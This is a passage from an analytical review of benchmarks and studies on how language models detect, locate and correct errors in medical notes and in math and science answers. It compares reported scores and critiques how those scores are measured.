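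The correction scores don't show this difference because they leave out missed errors. Scoring every missed error as zero would lower GPT-4.1 from 0.67 to about 0.45 but GPT-5 only from 0.65 to 0.61. By this measure, which is closer to an end-to-end rate, GPT-5 was clearly better. The measure still does not penalize needless rewrites of correct notes.

Both models had their lowest correction scores on errors in patient management. GPT-5 scored 0.54 on these and 0.71 on wrong diagnoses. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to reason across several sentences, but GPT-5 located the two kinds of error about equally well (85% and 84%). A more likely reason, at least for GPT-5, is that a patient usually has one correct diagnosis but several acceptable next steps, and the reference answer includes only one of them. GPT-4.1 located fewer management errors than diagnostic ones,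 so reasoning may matter more for that model.

### Letting a model rewrite the instructions

If the main problem is too many false alarms, better instructions might help without any examples. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested this with a prompt-improvement method called GEPA. The model under test reads small batches of exam-based training notes. A second model, the reflector, receives its answers along with the faulty sentences and their corrections, and rewrites the prompt to prevent similar mistakes. GEPA tries each new prompt on a separate set of notes and keeps those that do best on at least one note, so later rounds can combine different strategies. The researchers then run the best prompt once per test note. The reflector is not needed at this stage, so a hospital could run an open model on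 its own computers without sending notes elsewhere.

These are the detection accuracies with MEDEC's original prompt and with the best prompt from GEPA:

| Model | Exam notes | Hospital notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.720 → 0.816 | 0.576 → 0.729 | 0.669 → 0.785 |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 0.602 → 0.700 | 0.534 → 0.671 | 0.578 → 0.690 |
| Qwen3-14B (open-weight) | 0.635 → 0.673 | 0.553 → 0.701 | 0.606 → 0.683 |
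| Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | 0.552 → 0.642 | 0.530 → 0.576 | 0.544 → 0.619 |

GPT-5's score of 0.785 lies between the two doctors' scores of 0.796 and 0.716. The original conclusion that doctors outperform models at detecting these errors therefore no longer holds, although the doctors, unlike GPT-5, did not have the benefit of feedback from several thousand notes. The open Qwen3-32B with a rewritten prompt also did slightly better than GPT-5 with the original prompt. A comparison of open and closed models that uses a single untuned prompt may therefore measure how well the prompt suits each model.

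The original prompt works rather poorly with newer models. Myles and colleagues also used it with three other closed models from 2025 and got 0.674 for Grok 4, 0.658 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.547 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None matched the 0.70 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached a year earlier. The usual problem was that models flagged correct notes as wrong. Qwen3-32B did this with 76% of the correct exam notes. The prompt that GEPA produced for GPT-5 includes instructions to be conservative, to correct only what is clearly wrong, and not to treat acceptable differences in practice as errors. It also includes some medical facts, such as which bacterium most often infects the heart's tricuspid valve. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors.

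GPT-5 gained more on the hospital notes than on the exam notes, even though the procedure used only exam notes. Its weak initial results on hospital notes therefore probably came largely from flagging correct text, and less from unfamiliar medicine. Myles and colleagues scored only detection, so it is unknown whether the new prompts also improve corrections. The prompts' advice to change as little as possible could raise the correction score simply by keeping the wording close to the reference.

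### The same task in Chinese and Arabic

*MedErrBench* extends the test to 1,024 English, 1,000 Chinese and 482 Arabic texts. It adds five error types to MEDEC's: misread laboratory values and mistakes in physiology, anatomy, the appearance of tissue, and epidemiology. Most texts again come from exam questions, which language models turned into clinical notes, and two clinicians reviewed the results. The Arabic texts are the least reliable. Reviewers found medical problems, including outdated procedures, in about 12% of them.

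Each cell below gives detection accuracy, localization accuracy and the average of the three correction scores. The last row gives the scores for a program that always answers "no error".

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro (closed) | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.51 / 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.51 / 0.64 |
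| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.51 / 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.32 / 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 0.51 / 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.71 / 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.42 |
| MedGemma-4B (open-weight, medical) | 0.51 / 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
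| Always "no error" | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.45 |

The last row scores well because the benchmark gives full marks for correction when a model rightly says that a text has no error. A program that does nothing therefore outscores GPT-4o on English correction. In Arabic, MedGemma-4B, a small Google model trained on medical material, scores almost exactly the same as this program, so its apparent advantage over Gemini 2.0 Flash there is probably because it rarely reports errors. The researchers excluded Falcon, an Arabic model, because it answered "no error" for every text, although under their scoring it would have beaten several of the models they kept.

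Three Chinese models, Doubao and the two from DeepSeek, still stand out, and not only in Chinese. Doubao was far ahead in English, and DeepSeek-R1 detected the most errors in Arabic. The two DeepSeek models are open-weight and did much better than GPT-4o at locating errors in all three languages. But all these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests are small, with 208 English, 200 Chinese and 97 Arabic texts.

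The columns can't be used to rank the languages, because the three sets contain different texts of differing difficulty. In the English set, 91% of the texts require several steps of reasoning, whereas 61% of the Arabic ones require only recalling a fact. To separate the effect of language from that of difficulty, the researchers machine-translated the Chinese texts into English and Arabic. Most models did worse on the translations, with the largest drop in Arabic, though faulty translation could explain some of this.

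### Several agents in place of one

Another approach is to run the model several times in different roles. In *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025) had copies of GPT-4o debate each note with the help of web searches. Myles and colleagues report that this system detected errors with 78.8% accuracy on 500 exam-based notes. That is a little below the accuracy of GPT-5 with its rewritten prompt on the full exam set. In *BLUEmed*, You, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave two debating agents different medical sources and had them look for swapped medical terms. Both systems detect errors but do not correct them.

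MedGuards, from some of the researchers behind MedErrBench, also locates and corrects them. Two agents separately judge whether a note contains an error, each giving its reasons and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third agent reads both arguments and decides. Three more agents find the faulty sentence in the same way, and a single agent rewrites it. On MEDEC, the paper reports these scores for the plain model and for the same model inside the system:

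| Model | Detection | Localization | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.32 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.41 → 0.68 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0.38 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.35 → 0.51 |

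The correction scores include correct notes that a model rightly left alone, as in MedErrBench, so better detection automatically raises them. For the same reason, they are not comparable with the scores of Ben Abacha or Ahmed.

The gains are large, but some of them depend on weak baselines. Ben Abacha and colleagues measured plain GPT-4o-mini at 0.61 for detection and 0.48 for localization on the same test. Against those scores, the system's gains would be about 9 and 6 points. The DeepSeek-V3 results on MedErrBench are more troubling. In English, the model scored 0.41 for localization and 0.54 for correction inside MedGuards, while the plain model scored 0.58 and 0.71 in the MedErrBench paper. The plain model was also ahead on both measures in Chinese and Arabic. Only detection was consistently better with the agents, at 0.81 compared with 0.59 in English.

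The answer format also affects localization accuracy. In MedGuards, the agents write out the faulty sentence, and a program matches it to the closest sentence in the note. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, localization accuracy was 0.61 using this method and 0.36 when the agents had to give the sentence's number. If the plain models had to give a number, as in MEDEC's prompt, the change of format could account for all of MedGuards' gain in localization over them.

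It is also unclear how much debate between the agents helps. When two of them disagree about whether a note contains an error, one must be right, so a coin toss would settle half the cases correctly. The third agent was right in 47% of such cases with Doubao and 49% with GPT-4o-mini. Yet with GPT-4o-mini this arrangement beat a simple vote, 0.70 to 0.65, which is hard to reconcile with a third agent that does no better than chance. Much of the benefit may come from splitting up the task and generating more text. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, giving correction to a separate agent raised detection from 0.59 to 0.69 before any debate took place. The full system wrote about 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per note and took 7 seconds, compared with 48 tokens and 1.6 seconds for the plain model. Adding a second correction agent lowered the correction score from 0.55 to 0.37.

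Two doctors rated a small sample of the corrections, 20 cases for each system, from 0 to 3. With the agents, the average rating (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) rose from 0.43 to 0.48 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.38 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, still less than half the maximum. The doctors gave the same rating only 57.5% of the time, and improvements of this size on 20 cases could be due to chance.

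## The effect of model size and reasoning effort

Large models and models that write out their reasoning often do better at finding errors, but they usually also differ from the others in age, training data and developer. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open-weight models on Chinese hospital reports. The 18 reasoning models averaged 0.435 at identifying basic errors, and the other six averaged 0.321. The models came out over 16 months, and the newest did better overall. If the reasoning models were newer on average, part of the gap comes from something other than reasoning.

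Comparisons are more informative when they change one thing at a time. Some developers release one design in several sizes, such as the Gemma and Llama series that ReFACT tested, and some models have a setting for how much they reason. A larger model should mostly know more, while more reasoning should mostly help a model apply what it knows, for example by checking a diagnosis against each symptom.

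MedRECT allows both kinds of comparison. Iwase and colleagues tested 11 models in 17 configurations on 663 Japanese texts, 367 with errors, and 458 English texts, 243 with errors. The English texts are exam-based notes from MEDEC. Two open-weight models produced the Japanese texts by rewriting questions from the 2024 and 2025 national medical licensing exams as case notes that included a right or wrong answer. The two sets differ in content, so their scores can't be used to tell which language is harder.

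### Two sizes at three levels of effort

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Each cell below gives detection F1, the share of errors located, and the correction score, in which a missed error counts as zero.

| Model and effort | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.678 / 46.9% / 0.400 | 0.723 / 71.2% / 0.487 |
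| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.718 / 64.3% / 0.478 | 0.762 / 87.2% / 0.613 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.729 / 71.4% / 0.527 | 0.757 / 86.0% / 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.704 / 68.9% / 0.497 | 0.775 / 79.4% / 0.624 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.721 / 77.4% / 0.528 | 0.777 / 88.1% / 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.731 / 79.6% / 0.572 | 0.759 / 92.6% / 0.719 |

The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort on everything except English detection. Some of the margins were small, such as the lead of 2.5 points in Japanese localization, or about nine errors out of 367. Still, someone whose hardware can run only the smaller model can apparently make up for much of the difference in size by letting it write more.

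Size and effort partly substitute for each other. In Japanese, going from low to high effort added 24.5 points to the smaller model's localization score and 10.7 to the larger model's, which cut the larger model's lead from 22 points to 8. In English, the lead was less than one point at medium effort. Detection F1 changed much less, and in English the larger model's F1 was lower at high effort than at low.

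In *MedErrBench*, Google's MedGemma scored 0.44 for localization in English with 4 billion parameters but 0.25 with 27 billion, and the pattern was the same in Chinese and Arabic. However, much of the smaller model's score came from rarely reporting errors. The larger model rightly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence in 30% of texts, compared with 7% for the smaller (detection accuracy minus localization accuracy). Since half the texts contain an error, the larger model chose the wrong sentence in about 60% of the faulty ones. Some of this may be a problem with the answer format, because the larger model located 64.6% of the errors in MedRECT's English texts, which also come from US exam questions.

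### One model with and without thinking

Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning first, and a mode that answers directly. Both use the same parameters, though Iwase and colleagues also used different settings for generating the text. These are the differences, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Without thinking | With thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, detection F1 | 0.637 | 0.723 | +0.086 (0.051 to 0.124) |
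| Japanese, errors located | 48.0% | 72.5% | +24.5 points (17.5 to 31.7) |
| English, detection F1 | 0.704 | 0.740 | +0.037 (0.008 to 0.066) |
| English, errors located | 73.3% | 83.5% | +10.3 points (4.9 to 15.6) |

The intervals account for the choice of texts but not for variation between repeated runs. The gain in localization is too large to be explained by the choice of texts.

The way the researchers chose the Japanese texts probably enlarged the gain. They ran 11 trial configurations on the candidate texts and kept only those that one to seven of the configurations handled correctly, so the remaining texts are ones on which models differ. Both modes of Qwen3-32B were among the 11. On the 121 texts that would have passed the filter without the configurations tested later, the gain was 27 points, but the interval runs from 5 to 49 because only 37 of these texts contain an error. The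 English texts did not go through this filter, so their gain of 10 points is probably a better guide to what thinking adds on ordinary exam notes.

In Japanese, thinking helped most when the error was the choice of drug, where localization rose from 43% to 93% of 30 cases. Working through the case probably helps because the drug has to match the diagnosis, the patient's other conditions and the test results. *LSR-Ben* (2026) compares seven models with and without thinking on the related task of finding faulty steps in an argument. Thinking generally helped there too, except with reasoning by analogy.

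In MedRECT, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B in thinking mode located more errors than any of the three medical models. It located 72.5% of the Japanese errors, while HuatuoGPT-o1-72B located 62.1% with more than twice as many parameters. MedGemma 27B located 39.2% and MedResearcher-R1-32B 35.4%. In English, all three medical models located fewer errors than Qwen3-32B did even with thinking mode off. The test did not include the general models on which these three were built, so it can't show whether medical training helped or hurt them.

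Training for the task did help. Iwase and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 7,977 examples of medical error correction, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In thinking mode, localization rose by 9.0 points in Japanese (2.8 to 15.0) and 7.4 in English (2.5 to 12.3). The correction score rose from 0.482 to 0.563 in Japanese and from 0.597 to 0.714 in English, although some of that gain may come from the model learning how the reference corrections are worded. Detection F1 did not clearly change in either language. The trained model roughly matched the high-effort results of gpt-oss-120b, which is nearly four times its size.

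### The false alarms behind an F1 of 0.818

GPT-5 located 96.3% of the English errors, the most of any model, but its detection F1 was only 0.818. False alarms account for nearly all of the shortfall. If a model catches C of E errors, rearranging the formula for F1 gives the number of false alarms, A:

A = 2C / F1 − C − E

GPT-5 located 234 of the 243 errors, so it must have detected between 234 and 243 of them. The formula then gives between 95 and 108 false alarms on the 215 correct texts (44% to 50%). Without false alarms, GPT-5's F1 would have been at least 0.98. Its actual F1 was less than halfway from the flag-everything baseline of 0.693 to that score.

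For most models, the formula gives only a wide range. But Iwase and colleagues also ran most of the models on all 597 exam-based test notes in MEDEC, 311 faulty and 286 correct, and reported both accuracy and F1. Together, these two figures determine the number of false alarms almost exactly. GPT-5's accuracy of 71.7% means 169 wrong verdicts, and its F1 of 0.780 implies that 11 of them were misses and 158 were false alarms. The first and last columns below come from the same calculation.

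| Configuration | Errors caught | Errors located | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 91% | 55% |
| o3 | 86% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 69% | 66% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 89% | 74% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 93% | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 99% | 87% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 80% | 68% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 92% | 83% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93% | 79% | 69% |
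| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, trained for the task | 95% | 91% | 74% |

Higher reasoning effort made both gpt-oss models flag more texts as containing errors. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b caught about 31 more errors than at low effort but raised about 62 more false alarms, so its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.5%. About 8 of the 13 points it gained in localization came from flagging more texts, and about 5 from locating errors more accurately. At low effort, it pointed to the right sentence for 83% of the errors it caught. At that rate, catching 99% of the errors, as it did at high effort, would have raised localization from 74% to 82%. By contrast, Qwen3-32B caught slightly more errors and raised slightly fewer false alarms with thinking enabled.

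*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) suggests why such false alarms may be hard to filter out. It tracks small models' confidence as they reason about whether a text contains a hallucination. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, but in cases that ended in a false alarm, the models grew steadily more confident that something was wrong, until they were almost certain. Acting only on the most confident warnings would therefore not have removed these mistakes.

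Some of the errors flagged in the clinical texts labelled correct may be real, because not all of those texts are free of errors. One of the 597 texts gives a patient's height as "5 ft 40 in". Another lists an LDL cholesterol of 130, although the other values in the note imply 208. Iwase and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen for such problems and removed 139 texts, including 71 labelled correct, which left the 458 in MedRECT. If GPT-5's results on the two sets come from the same answers, it had flagged between 50 and 63 of those 71, or 70% to 89%. That is far above its rate on the remaining texts labelled correct, so a fair number of its flags were probably justified.

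This doesn't justify the other 44% to 50%, but clinicians did not systematically review the remaining texts either, so some may still contain mistakes. The invented muscle enzymes in the dermatomyositis note show that at least some of the alarms are false, but a doctor would have to read a sample of them to estimate how many.

### Computation in training and in answering

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection*, studied model size and reasoning effort in terms of the computation each requires. Train-time computation is used to build a model and grows with the model's size and the amount of training data. Test-time computation is used to answer and grows with the length of the reasoning. The researchers gave eight models 587 of the same exam-based notes and counted an error as found only if the model identified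 both the right sentence and the right type of error.

| Model | Emphasis | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training | 0.621 | 0.477 |
| o1 | Answering | 0.546 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training | 0.461 | 0.566 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answering | 0.605 | 0.572 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models are stricter and more efficient at detecting errors, while reasoning models are better at correcting them. Their figures don't support the claim about detection well. GPT-4 was more precise than o1, but DeepSeek-V3 was less precise than DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek comparison is cleaner because both models were built on the same base model. The reasoning model was more accurate in both pairs, and GPT-4's accuracy of 0.477 is about what a program would get by never reporting an error. The researchers focused on precision because they wanted to catch as many errors as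 possible, but recall is the measure of how many errors a model catches.

The evidence on correction is somewhat better. Both reasoning models scored higher than their counterparts at correcting the errors they had detected. GPT-4 graded the corrections, including its own, so any bias toward its own answers would have worked against this result. On one sample note, the reasoning models took about twice as long, with o1 taking 14 seconds to GPT-4's 7 and DeepSeek-R1 taking 17 to DeepSeek-V3's 9.

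The study also reports that statistically combining several models gave an accuracy of 0.690 (confidence interval 0.521 to 0.858), compared with 0.477 for GPT-4 and 0.629 for o1 alone. Because the interval includes o1's accuracy, it is unclear whether combining models was any better than using o1.

*From zero-shot to fine-tuning* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested the two DeepSeek models, using Chinese ultrasound reports with planted errors. Some of the errors were omissions or misspellings, so the test only partly measures how well models find factual errors. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 56% of the errors with a precision of 0.62, and DeepSeek-V3 found 38% with a precision of 0.73. Reasoning raised recall but lowered precision, whereas it had raised precision in the exam notes. Task training again mattered more than size. After training on 1,050 reports, Qwen3-14B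 had an average F1 of 0.739 across the six error types, compared with 0.547 for DeepSeek-V3, which is almost fifty times larger and was given examples in the prompt.

### When the text offers no clues

A clinical note usually contains evidence against the error that a reasoning model can use. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested facts that a model either knows or doesn't: closing values of a US stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked the models for each fact directly and also had them judge a true statement and a slightly altered one. Each cell shows the share of correct responses at low and then medium reasoning effort.

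| Model | States the fact | Accepts the true version | Rejects the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 |

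When the text gives no hint of the answer, a model must state the fact itself to correct an error. Larger models were much better at this, and more reasoning made no difference. The size comparison is imperfect because the developers trained the smaller models partly to imitate larger ones, and GPT-5.4 nano often declined to answer. Davidson and colleagues also did not test high reasoning effort. Still, it is hard to see how any amount of reasoning could produce a fact that the model never stored, such as a lottery number.

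*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a small and a large Qwen model answering the same medical exam question. Their explanations were equally fluent, but a single anatomical fact made one answer right and the other wrong.

Reasoning also seems to help little unless the model already has some relevant knowledge. In *Encyclo-K* (2025), which builds its questions from statements of knowledge, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27.8 to 37.3 but that of the 1.7-billion-parameter version only from 17.0 to 18.3. In the gpt-oss results, by contrast, the smaller model usually gained more from increased effort. With 20 billion parameters, it may already have enough medical knowledge for these exam notes.

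Reasoning helps most with locating errors, at least when the text contains clues. On the 597 exam notes, the two gpt-oss models located 11 to 13 points more errors at high effort than at low effort. At the same effort, the larger model ranged from 1 point behind the smaller one to 8 points ahead. Correction depends on both effort and model size. Among the errors that gpt-oss caught, the correction score rose with effort by 0.086 in the smaller model and 0.037 in the larger, and the larger model led by 0.034 to 0.095. If the right answer can't be inferred from the text, model size matters far more.

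Reasoning helps least with detecting errors. In both model families Davidson tested, larger models were better at telling true facts from false ones, but more reasoning effort mostly changed how readily a model objected. With more effort, gpt-oss flagged more of the correct clinical notes, while GPT-5.4 accepted more of the false statements.

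## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

Models usually score much lower at correcting errors than at detecting them, as GPT-4o did on ReFACT's science answers. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a model that guesses would get half of the yes-or-no verdicts right but almost none of the exact corrections.

### Adjusting for lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the verdict for a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) / 2, which gives

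k = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

The formula assumes that half of the answers are corrupted. Wang and colleagues' precision, recall and accuracy figures for the three models below imply that 49% to 51% of the judged answers were corrupted, although they cite class imbalance as their reason for reporting F1.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Detection, adjusted | Terms restored | Lag before adjusting | Lag after |
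|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Most of the lag disappears. GPT-4o's remaining 6 points are about twice the standard error for samples of this size, so chance could account for much of them. The 18 points that remain for each open model are too many to attribute to chance. The correction scores are a little uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.44 for Gemma and 0.23 for Llama, while its results table gives lower figures. The table is probably right, since its figures match Wang and colleagues' page for the dataset. If 0.44 were right, Gemma would have no lag.

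The comparison also mixes different errors, because the detection scores cover negations and swaps but the correction scores cover only swaps. The researchers' early trials suggest that GPT-4o could have fixed nearly all 527 negations. If it had fixed all of them, its correction rate over the whole set would be about 0.66, nearly twice its adjusted detection score. That rate would reveal little about its knowledge of science, since reversing a sentence already marked as wrong takes hardly any scientific knowledge. A fairer comparison would use detection scores for swaps alone, which the paper does not report. If GPT-4o was worse at detecting swaps than negations, as it was at locating them, the gap between its detection and correction scores on swaps may be close to zero.

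### Reasons a found error stays unfixed

A model can detect a factual error without being able to correct it. Correction takes more knowledge because ruling out one value leaves all the others possible. For example, a reader may be sure that *Ghost* did not come out in 1994 without knowing which year it did.

Other reasons come from the test itself, such as strict grading and references that list only one of several acceptable corrections. ReFACT's correction prompt also makes the task harder by replacing the wrong term with a blank, so a model never sees the "your RNA" that might have suggested "your DNA".

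Models' ability to fix errors does not always lag far behind their ability to find them. Models have proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the errors in a set of AI papers and for 95% of the errors they flagged in radiology reports. To test how much of the lag comes from a real weakness in fixing, researchers can tell a model that it has made an error, or where the error is, and see how it responds.

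### Telling a model that it is wrong

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used 709 mathematics questions in a multiple-choice format, which removes the problem of rival corrections and strict grading. Each question comes with an answer, which may be wrong, and four explanations. The task is to pick the explanation that leads to that answer. After a model chose, the researchers told it whether it was right, without revealing the right choice, and let it answer again. A model that dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors.

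| Model | First accuracy | Errors fixed after being told |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |

The share fixed, adjusted for guessing in the same way as the ReFACT scores, is 12% for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for Claude and zero for GPT-4o. Mistral Large and Llama did worse than guessing, so they must often have repeated the rejected choice or chosen another tempting wrong one. Tao and colleagues think that models often stick to a confident wrong answer when told only that it is "incorrect". The best and worst models here, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, are both open-weight.

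The models could partly detect their own errors. When asked to reconsider without any hint about which answers were wrong, they changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their accuracy barely moved. Newer models did no better, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1%. Paid volunteers without special training, who also got no hint, improved from 83% to 88% on average.

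Fixing is therefore harder than finding on this test. But the models had already failed these questions once, so the test covers the questions on which their knowledge or reasoning was weakest. When a model corrects someone else's text, the errors aren't selected for that model's weaknesses.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which Llama models were told that they had made an error but not where. With one of the paper's methods, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 45% to 58% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers and hard to guess. Taking the most common of ten separate answers, without any information about errors, also gave 58%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, telling the model it had made an error raised accuracy from 52% to 69%, while taking the most common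 of ten answers gave only 56%. GPQA has four options per question, so some of that gain may come from the model ruling out its first answer.

### Telling a model where the error is

Li's study, in which Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it recognized, also tested hints about where the errors were. Three models attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and then reviewed their own wrong answers.

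| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognized as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Fixed without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Fixed with a hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Fixed within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

DeepSeek was the most accurate model but fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own labelling, calculation slips, which are easy to fix on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

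The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a paradox is weak. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), and the confidence interval, from 6% to 35%, includes the rates of the other two models. The models also worked on different errors, and the 30 problems that DeepSeek got wrong are probably harder than the 168 that GPT-3.5 got wrong. To compare how well models fix errors, researchers would need to give them the same ones. Tao and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern, in which the most accurate model fixed the largest share of errors. However, DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 37 of their questions, so that result is also uncertain.

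Li also states that location hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek went from 5 fixes to 8. Each hint came from the model's own attempt to locate its error, so a wrong hint could direct it to a correct step. True locations seem to work better. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could repair an error once shown where it was, but could not reliably find it themselves. For school mathematics, that would make locating the error the weaker step, whereas in Tao's test the models struggled even after learning which answers were wrong.

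The models could achieve the high scores after three rounds without much insight into errors. If each round were a fresh attempt with the same success rate as the first, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's, close to the 68% and 61% that Li measured.

### What happens when a model changes its answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often models change an answer and how often the new answer is wrong. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, in 14 combinations of model, test and method. In some combinations, a model reviewed its own answer, and in others three copies of it debated for five rounds.

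In debates, the rate at which models changed their answers ranged from 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems to 21% for GPT-4.1 on competition problems. But in all 14 combinations, more than half of the new answers were wrong. The share ranged from 53% for Gemini debating GPQA questions to 94% for Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics. When the open gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-4.1 reviewed their answers to hard mathematics problems, similar shares of their new answers were wrong (67% and 65%).

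Nilayam and colleagues conclude that detection varies by model and test, while models usually fail to correct errors in every setting. But they count any changed answer as a detection. Nobody told the models that they had erred, so a model could also change a right answer to a wrong one. The paper reports that this happened in under 2% of all changes, which is hard to reconcile with its own results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its GPQA answers, it changed 21.65% of them, and 34% of the new answers were right. Those corrections alone should have raised its accuracy by about 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 2 points, so it must have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 9% of the questions.

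Some of those losses may be answers that the grading program couldn't read. Such answers made up less than 6% of the total, so at least 3 points' worth of right answers, or about one change in six, became wrong. By this estimate, GPT-4.1 fixed between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers it changed, rather than the 34% that the paper's measure suggests. Much of the apparent failure to fix errors may therefore be a failure to recognize correct answers.

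### The same error from a user and from the model

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished between these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already begins with the wrong answer. The model succeeds if its final answer is correct.

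Tsui tested 14 open-weight models, none in a reasoning mode, on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by a language model. The table shows the average share of errors the models corrected. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" |
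|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
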